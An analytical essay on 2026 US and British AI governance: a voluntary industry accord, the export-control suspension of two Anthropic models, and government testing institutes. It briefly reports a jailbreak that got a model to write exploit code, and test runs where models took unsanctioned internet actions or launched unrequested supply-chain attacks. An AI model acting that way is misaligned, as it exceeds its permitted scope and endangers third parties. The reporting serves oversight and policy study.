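On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to coordinate federal AI policy. It has four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. It is to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of adopting its charter. It adopted the charter on 15 October, so the report is due in mid-February 2027.

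Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, while Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers and did not discuss new laws or rules. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and its leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

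The president set up the Force without an act of Congress, so it has no statutory power of its own to demand documents, fine a company or withdraw a model. Its leaders have powers in their other jobs, and Ferguson's are the most relevant because his commission can investigate and sue. A reporting system could still be useful, because it would give officials evidence they do not get under the accord. But companies decide what to report, since the Force cannot compel them, and they may report less if they think Ferguson will use the information against them.

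Officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on a timetable, CNA reported, citing a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have the independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

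These dates let outsiders check part of a vague promise. On New Year's Day, for example, anyone can ask whether Meta has an auditor. Meeting the dates won't show much about the quality of the audits, though. The auditors are to start work up to a month before the standards exist, and because the standards are internal, each auditor may measure its client against a different one. The board committees may first meet before an auditor has had time to complete much of an assessment. Those meetings also come about two weeks before the Force's own report is due, so the Force will probably have little evidence of whether the accord works when it advises on what should come next.

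### Whether a broken promise is deception

The accord creates no penalty, but a company that breaks a public promise may violate the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids deceptive commercial practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. A company that advertised its membership of the accord but never hired an auditor could well meet that test. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this possibility makes the agreement enforceable.

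The theory works best for factual promises with a date attached. It is hard to apply to a vague word like "robust", and Cato itself asks what agency or document would decide whether a company's controls were robust. The commission would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. The accord's wording helps with this, because it presents the controls as a way to build trust with customers and the public.

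Even in a successful case, the commission would usually obtain only an order or a settlement at first, and civil penalties would follow if the company violated it. Facebook, now Meta, settled a case about its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the settlement. The penalty was large, but it came seven years later, which is a very long time in frontier AI. The order may matter more than the later fine, because it can require outside assessments for many years, making a voluntary audit compulsory.

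The remedy covers only what a company has promised. A developer that never signed the accord cannot break it, and a signatory can reduce its exposure by announcing that it will do less in future, much as Anthropic did in February when it withdrew its pledge to pause. A deception case would also do little to help the port operator in the earlier example, which was never Calder's customer and was not misled by anything Calder said.

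David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, also points to securities law, arguing that it and other legal authorities would penalise companies that fail to deal with problems their controls or auditors uncover. AI safety advocates told Reuters that such laws act only after harm occurs. The remedies mostly do come afterwards, but the prospect of a lawsuit can change conduct beforehand, and an audit makes the lawsuit easier to win. Cato makes a similar point about negligence. A court that can read what an auditor told the board can better distinguish recklessness from a real accident. The claimant would first have to obtain the report, which the company has no duty to publish.

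The government's discretion over enforcement is another problem. Ferguson helps lead the body that promotes the accord, and he may be reluctant to announce that a signatory has broken it. A hostile administration could be eager to announce a breach. Cato complains that the document sets no limits on sanctions, which could range from a lawsuit to a de facto ban through export controls, a tool the government had already used against Anthropic. A company therefore can't tell whether it would go unpunished for breaking a promise or lose its whole market.

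### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The Biden White House had already secured eight voluntary commitments from fifteen companies in 2023, including commitments to test models, share information about risks and protect model weights. Apple joined in 2024. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One indicator is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched the public documents of all 16 companies up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever a company's own material showed it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters,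 and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67, Nvidia 50 and Apple 13. Of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord, all but Musk's had also signed in 2023, and those five averaged 71 per cent.

The results differ sharply by subject. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Watermarking of audio and images scored 92 per cent, partly because companies that make no audio or images received the points automatically. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

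Wang and colleagues measured disclosure, so a zero can mean that a company did the work but didn't disclose it. Companies have a decent reason not to disclose how they protect model weights, since a detailed account could help a thief. A high score doesn't prove much about the pledge's effect either, because the company might have done the same without it. The study is therefore weak evidence that companies broke their commitments, but much better evidence that the public could not find out whether they had. Wang and colleagues blame this on the lack of any mechanism to monitor the commitments.

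That weakness matters because the accord mostly covers work inside companies, where disclosure was poorest in 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be precise, fit each company's business and allow public verification. The December dates make the accord more precise than the 2023 pledges, and the auditors and board committees provide monitoring that those pledges lacked. But Nvidia, whose main business is chips, signed the same text as OpenAI, and the public still has no right to see the results.

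Voluntary pledges also depend on who is in office. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked the 16 companies whether they would keep their promises to Biden. Only some said explicitly that they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

### The argument over self-regulation

Cato defends the accord on grounds of flexibility and expertise. A statute that prescribed particular tests might be out of date within months, whereas companies can revise their controls as models change. Specialist auditors can find a flawed process before it hurts anyone, and because they need no government licence, a company can hire whoever knows most. Sacks had argued against a regulator in August, in a dispute with Amodei that Fortune (2026) reported. He wrote that it would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor-vehicle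 offices known for their queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, caught up.

The need for flexibility is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of a statute, but it doesn't explain why only the companies should see the results. A queue is a real risk if the office is understaffed, but the United States has only about five frontier developers. Fatima Khan argues that at this scale the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster than a private auditing industry could be built up. Her argument would be weaker if every update and internal use of a model needed its own review. The threat from China is harder to dismiss as a reason to avoid long delays, but it is a weak reason to stop an official from reading an audit report.

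Lina Khan opposed the whole approach in an opinion article. She argues that liability law already covers AI companies, and she compares the accord to the self-governance schemes that Meta began around 2018. She thought those schemes were designed to keep the government away, and jury trials later revealed that Meta had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. She wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies. She is less fair to Amodei, whom she describes as proposing that companies police themselves. That description fits the accord he signed better than the law he asked for. In June he had called for a government power to block releases, and thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that his follow-up essay set out five elements as a minimum for legislation.

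In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, takes a similar position on self-regulation in general. He is concerned with making developers' decisions serve the public interest, which an auditor does not assess by checking only whether a company's controls work as the company intended. A company's interests match the public's less closely when harms fall on strangers, such as the port operator, and a company racing its rivals may accept a risk that the public would refuse. This weakens the argument that the two interests largely coincide because a serious failure would ruin the company too.

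Even the accord's supporters see a problem with companies outside it. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but are not among the six. Cato, which supports the agreement, concedes that a new frontier developer could decline to follow it, and that smaller firms had no say in standards that courts might apply to them as industry custom.

Supporters can answer that the accord is a beginning. Its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains many of the same ideas. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, saw the signing as a shift towards admitting the safety concerns are serious. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations saw it as an attempt to look responsive without regulating. The earlier pledges support Duffy's reading, because three years after companies promised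 to behave well until regulation arrived, Congress was still considering a bill.

Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in the House, proposed a smaller change. He welcomed the independent auditors but said they should report to an independent federal agency. Companies could still design their own controls, but the agency, not just their directors, would learn when those controls failed.

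## The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models

The White House accord gave officials no power over a release, but they had already used a licence requirement to take two models off the market. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. The controls stayed in force for 18 days.

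### From Amazon's finding to the shutdown

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying system. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer networks. Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

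Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. It promptly told Anthropic what its researchers had found, but the finding reached the government partly by chance. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

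Accounts of 12 June differ. An administration official told reporters that the government had spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and described the problem only as a "national security threat". Amodei asked for more time and information and did not agree to withdraw the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

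Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. The letter required a licence for access by foreign persons, meaning anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The worldwide outage made the order harder to ignore, and Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

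### What the government knew

The government had some knowledge of Fable 5 before Amazon's report. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards before launch. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic also wrote that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence, so the company had to infer that a report it had reviewed was the basis for the order.

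It is less clear whether any government body tested Amazon's claim before the order. A White House official said that the findings had gone to the National Security Agency and that officials felt they had "proof", according to *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, The Executive Brief's summary of press reports. That could mean that the agency repeated the tests or only that someone there read the report, and it had about a day to do either. Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that administers export controls, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. In late July, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated the claims.

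CAISI, the government's testing body, examined both the original and the improved safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reports that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's account of a regulator's opinion, and strong safeguards can still have a flaw. But if the account is accurate, the officials best placed to judge thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order.

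Anthropic's own tests also supported its position. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack. One of these was Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so a foreign attacker who lost access to Fable 5 would still have had this ability. In its first statement, Anthropic had mentioned only the identification of minor, known vulnerabilities. It acknowledged the attack code eighteen days later.

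These comparisons don't fully answer the government's worry. An administration official said rival models did not pose the same risk because they were not as capable as Mythos, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. On this view, it hardly mattered which flaws the researchers had found, because somebody had got past the safeguards within two days and the model behind them could do much more harm.

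Anthropic replied that its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests, deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass had let through only requests within that margin. Whether the same method could also have let harmful requests through is a technical question, and the order should have depended on the answer. A competent outside tester might have answered it in days, but the public has seen only Anthropic's answer.

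### What Anthropic did to get the models back

The government never published the conditions for lifting the controls. Anthropic worked with officials on a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more of customers' ordinary programming requests.

Mythos 5 has weaker safeguards than Fable 5, but it returned first because the government could limit who used it. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in a letter that Fortune (2026) described. He removed the licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general sale the next day.

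Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work beside official testers, provide computing power for government research and report serious jailbreaks quickly. The company presented these promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so an outsider can't tell which, if any, were conditions for bringing the models back.

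Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first of these. A shared scale would have given officials and the company specific scores to debate in June. But the companies drafting it have an interest in where the threshold for government action is set, and officials would need their own testers to check the scores.

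### Whether a query is an export

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. The bureau had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

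Export law fits a model's weights fairly well. A company that sends them to a server abroad is exporting them. Letting a foreign engineer in San Francisco work with them directly is probably a "deemed export", because the regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. An ordinary user sends queries to an American server and receives answers, but never the weights, and it is unclear whether Anthropic exports anything by providing those answers.

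Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to the model is probably not an export. In a 2016 rule, the bureau said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and the bureau has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

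Commerce could reply that an AI model's answers give away more than a cloud service does, because a rival can distil the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic would find this argument awkward to dismiss, since it has often complained that foreign laboratories do this. The essay responds that if the possibility of laborious copying doesn't turn object code into a release, it shouldn't turn a model's answers into one either. That seems right for the occasional user, who couldn't distil anything from a few hundred queries.

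Rozenshtein finds the government's authority "facially plausible" and suggests a different legal route. An individual answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop, for example, a cyberattack tool. But most answers contain no such information, so Commerce could justify banning all of them only by showing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones. The legal question then depends on the same technical dispute, which was still unsettled when the letter went out.

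Congress also seems to have thought the law unclear. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered such use. One provision Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to every foreigner and did not explain which of those uses the models made possible. Commerce also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which fits better but still requires an export.

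Even if the order was lawful, it was a strange way to deal with a faulty safeguard. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a Canadian programmer. It also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the model, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been needed to fix it.

### The customer who sued

The first legal challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian programmers in Canada. It sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to set the order aside and saying it would also seek an injunction. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, since a company can't win back ground it loses to competitors during a suspension. It also said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic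 customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

The government lifted the controls a week later, and no court is known to have ruled on Legion's claim. Courts are usually reluctant to decide whether to cancel an order that has already ended, so whether a query is an export may remain unsettled until Commerce issues another order. Legion had also asked for access, and a ruling that the order was unlawful would not by itself have compensated it for the weeks it lost.

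Anthropic, which knew most about the evidence, did not join Legion LegalTech's suit. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company, when asked about the suit, said it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership". A developer that needs officials' consent to restore its product has good reason to be polite to them. Although the order was meant to improve security, it also interrupted an evaluation of the models by Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the few public bodies able to test their security.

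### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon. It had refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and its head, Pete Hegseth, announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". Anthropic sued over the label in Washington and California, and the litigation was continuing in both places in late June.

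Anthropic had no formal authority over the armed forces, but it tried to use the terms for its own product to impose a rule on surveillance and weapons that Congress had not written. A serious democratic objection is that voters can remove a president who misuses the army but have no vote on Anthropic's terms of service. Yet a supplier is normally free to turn down a sale, and the Pentagon was free to buy from another company. The label went further than switching suppliers because it put pressure on Anthropic's other customers, who had no part in the dispute. Rozenshtein calls the label "legally dubious" and thinks the government had a better legal case for the June order.

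The dispute also raised suspicion that the June order was meant to punish Anthropic. David Sacks wrote that anyone who connected the two was wrong, Tom's Hardware reported. But Hegseth connected them himself, celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber capabilities. However, an administration that mainly wanted to punish Anthropic would probably not have let Fable 5 return after 18 days. The evidence doesn't settle what motivated the order, and the government could have reduced the suspicion by publishing its reasons.

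### Proof of power, or power without knowledge

On one reading, the government proved in June that it can stop a frontier model. The models were unavailable about nine hours after the call that Anthropic's source described. The government also got a stronger safeguard and promises of earlier access. Burnside, writing for a law firm's clients, expects more such orders because the government "now knows the tool works". Sacks defended the order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put a consumer product ahead of safety.

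Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the legal version of this defence, that the careful course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. This is a good argument for a short suspension. If officials have a credible report that a powerful model is open to attackers, they may be right to act before they are sure, since a successful cyberattack can't be undone. Amazon's report was credible partly because Amazon had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic and little to gain from embarrassing it. But the argument gets weaker each day, because officials have had more time to test the claim. It also doesn't justify withholding the details from the company that had to make the repair.

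The tool worked because Anthropic ran the model on its own computers and obeyed the letter within hours. A developer that had published its model's weights could not have recalled them. Reddie notes that such open models have so far not faced export restrictions, partly because nobody can contain them after publication.

The less favourable reading is that the government used its formal authority without enough technical capacity to judge the case. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it overruled the agent while knowing little about the options. It depended on a private company, Amazon, for its knowledge, which gave Amazon much of the real authority over Anthropic's product for a day or so. The next company to call the Treasury about a model might be a competitor of the model's developer. Rasser objects to a system in which "private, unvalidated corporate claims dictate public outcomes", and wants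 a permanent agency to review such claims.

This reading may be a little unfair to the government, which did have testers at the National Security Agency and CAISI. But no procedure required officials to wait for the testers' judgment or show it to anyone. More testing capacity would have helped little in June unless someone had been required to consult the testers.

The Cato Institute makes a rule-of-law objection that would hold even if the technical case had been sound. No statute written for AI sets out when the executive may withdraw a model. The executive does not have to meet a set threshold or publish its reasons, and a company has no defined route of appeal. Cato fears that a president could use the same power against a company whose models he considers "too woke", or one that has annoyed him. Cato goes too far in claiming that a company cannot go to court, since Legion did. But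 a judge can do little with a secret letter that doesn't describe the danger, and the model's developer may be afraid to sue.

Michael's comments in October strengthened this objection. When The Information asked him whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and said the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. He also said that Anthropic was under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model. If the 90-minute deadline began at 1 p.m., it expired at 2:30 and the letter came almost three hours later, so his two-hour figure is right only if the final refusal came in mid-afternoon.

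The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* presented Michael's remarks as a warning to companies that don't cooperate with the government. That differs from the reason given in June, because a company's cooperation doesn't determine whether its model is dangerous. Michael also spoke of acting with urgency if there were "a real issue", so he may have had only real dangers in mind, but companies have to plan for the possibility that refusing to cooperate would be enough to trigger controls. Cato describes the remarks as possible jawboning, in which officials use the threat of unstated penalties to obtain an agreement that is voluntary in name. The six companies that signed the White House accord had all seen the shutdown of Anthropic's two models in June.

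Anthropic objected more to how the government used its power than to the power itself. Days before the letter, Amodei had proposed a blocking power that would depend on an outside assessment and include protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The order included neither, and it came ten days after an executive order that had relied on voluntary testing. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House in July. With a shutdown power written for AI, the government would at least not have to argue that a Canadian programmer's question counts as an export.

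## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States each run an office that examines frontier models before release. When American officials took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026, they could consult government testers but were not required to wait for their findings. The two offices' records are good evidence on whether a state can build enough technical capacity to judge a model without relying on the developer's word.

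### Two offices that depend on consent

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month it hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 (AI Security Institute, *Our fourth progress report*). The institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory powers over companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it can't compel a developer to share a model and has to rely on goodwill.

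The American counterpart, CAISI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes standards but does not regulate companies. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the testing programme began under President Biden and was meant to mirror safety institutes abroad. CAISI now has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate their models before release, mainly for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

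| | AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| Began | November 2023 | Under the Biden administration |
| Technical staff | More than 100 (June 2026) | No comparable figure |
| Funding | £66 million a year (June 2026) | About $100 million a year implied by a draft House bill |
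| Computing power | Priority access to over £1.5 billion of national research computing (June 2026) | No comparable figure |
| Access to models | Voluntary, before and after release | Voluntary agreements, before release |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute itself. The £1.5 billion is the value of public computers that it shares with other researchers, so it is a poor guide to how much computing the institute can use in a given week. But the institute has over 100 specialists, which makes it a serious research group, compared with just over 30 on one of its early web pages.

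### What the British tests found

In April 2026 the institute tested whether Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, could attack a simulated network. The full attack took 32 steps, and the model completed it in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so it gives only a rough idea of how reliably the model could attack even this network. But one complete success was enough to show that the model could carry out the full attack. Although a government team had built this demanding test and run it on a leading model, Anthropic still decided who could use the model.

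In July the institute tested whether models do only what they are allowed to do. In 122 runs it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, or about one for every six runs. To count such actions, testers need full records of what the models did, and a public body can normally get these only for its own runs. The rate doesn't measure how often ordinary customers would encounter the problem, because their tasks differ from the institute's.

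The September result was the most awkward for a developer. The Next Web reported that the institute had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets lay outside the task. The figure for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 per cent. The tests were simulated, and customers get the model with its filters on. Even so, the comparison shows that a state can detect when a new model behaves worse than its predecessor, which a developer might prefer not to publicise.

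The institute published that figure on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released Astra. If the institute told OpenAI privately before the release, OpenAI went ahead anyway. OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, at about the same time and for a related fault, but presented the decision as its own. None of the three results is known to have delayed a model.

The institute probably affects safeguards more than release dates. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), reported that the institute's testing had identified many vulnerabilities in developers' models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number found before release in the dozens. When a developer repairs a safeguard before launch because of these tests, customers may never hear of it. However, the number of flaws found doesn't show how many the testers missed. The institute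 and others had tried to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but Amazon's researchers found a way past some of them within two days.

### The American order of June 2026

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that invited developers to show the government their models before release. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, applies to "covered frontier models", those whose ability to carry out cyberattacks exceeds a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, decides which models qualify, using classified tests. He consults other officials, but CAISI makes no decision of its own. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department was already running a voluntary testing programme and that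 the order contains no specifics on safety testing.

A participating developer can ask whether its model qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and let officials help choose those partners. An earlier draft provided for 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the original text would make American companies less competitive.

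A company may refuse all of this. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or advance approval for AI models. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* concludes that companies can choose when and how to engage, though one that declines could face criticism if its model later proves harmful to national security. A company confident in its product might not feel much pressure from that risk. The order concentrates on cyberattacks. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it, so officials would have to rely on CAISI's separate agreements.

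The agencies had until 1 August to set up the system. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't easily see how officials have used it. In September the White House asked developers to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews, which suggests that such reviews were taking place. But when officials had an urgent concern about a model in June, they used an export licence, because the order gave them no power to require a repair or a delay. Crowell & Moring read the September accord as a move away from the official scrutiny sought by the order and towards companies policing themselves.

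Even a voluntary system could be valuable if officials learned enough from it to use their other powers well. Ropes & Gray (2026) regard the NSA's tests and the review period as a significant institutional structure and as the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic before the 60 days for building that system had ended, so the June shutdown is not a fair test of it.

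### Pay, and where the staff come from

People who can test frontier models can earn more by building them, so Britain offers them special pay. The AI Security Institute advertised for cybersecurity researchers at three levels of seniority, with packages of £85,000 to £135,000. The most senior post had a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £56,230 to £66,230, so the government is in effect paying these specialists about twice the normal rate.

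The packages are still below what private companies pay, but closing more of the gap would have a modest cost. A hundred specialists at £135,000 would cost £13.5 million a year in salaries, about a fifth of the institute's budget. Doubling their pay would cost another fifth. Ministers might find it politically hard to defend paying a government tester £270,000, but the state could afford it.

Hiring rules are another obstacle. Civil servants normally have to win their posts in open competition, which is slow when a company can make an offer within days. The institute took its difficulties to the recruitment regulator, the Civil Service Commission, in 2024. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the people the institute wanted as among the most heavily recruited in their fields. The government can make exceptions, and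 Civil Service Commission (2025) records list a head of testing whom the institute appointed to a temporary 24-month post.

These measures have worked well enough for the institute to grow. But growth doesn't show whether the best candidates turned it down, and staff on two-year posts soon leave and take their experience with them. Judging by its June order, the United States has done less on pay, though Trump told the government's personnel office to expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists. Fatima Khan expects CAISI to run short of experts before it runs short of computing power, which seems reasonable.

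Secondments, in which another employer lends a specialist for a fixed time, avoid much of the salary problem. They work best when the lender is a university or an intelligence agency. A specialist on loan from a frontier developer would know the most about that developer's methods, but could hardly be trusted to report on a company she would soon rejoin.

The same worry applies to other people who move between government and industry. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist and research director have led teams at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Without such people the institute would know far less. So far there is little sign that they favour their old employers, and the institute did publish the Astra figures, which were bad for OpenAI.

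Testers may be biased more by future employers than by past ones. A tester on a 24-month contract has to think about her next job, and the companies she is testing are among the most likely to offer her one. Barring her from joining them for a year after she leaves would reduce the temptation to go easy on them, but it would also make the post harder to fill unless the government paid her for that year. That expense would be small compared with the harm done by a test that nobody trusted.

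### Keeping up with the models

British testers had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, and the strongest models since then had improved even faster. Over a year, task length grows 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months and 5.3-fold if it doubles every five, so a test that was hard for last year's models may be useless for this year's.

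Harder tests also cost more. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute warned in July that cheap evaluations could make a model look less capable than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A model may fail at an attack with a little computing power and succeed with more. A criminal group might not pay for the larger amount, but a hostile state could. Public testers who can't afford the larger test will tend to report that a model is safer than it is, and the developer will have no commercial reason to correct them.

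The pace of releases is therefore a problem, but a limited one. A government can concentrate on the few models likely to be much more capable than their predecessors, and it can use the same software to test all of them. The British institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, for free, and testers elsewhere use it too. As the delegation example showed, the government also doesn't have to know as much as the developer.

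Government institutes can buy computing power more easily than they can get time to test. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might be Critical. An institute that gets access late in such a period can check for a few known dangers but can hardly investigate an unexpected result. It can get more time only if the developer grants it or a law requires it.

### Access that somebody else can withdraw

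The British institute's access to new models proved insecure in September. Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had completed their reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access resumed after 17 days. That is a short interruption for a research programme, but it would have covered well over half of the time between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release.

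In this case the developers' home government asked them to withdraw access, whereas critics of voluntary testing usually worry that developers will do so on their own. Britain had no legal claim against the developers or their government. CAISI, the American institute, is better placed because the companies are within US jurisdiction, but it too has only agreements that a company may decline to renew.

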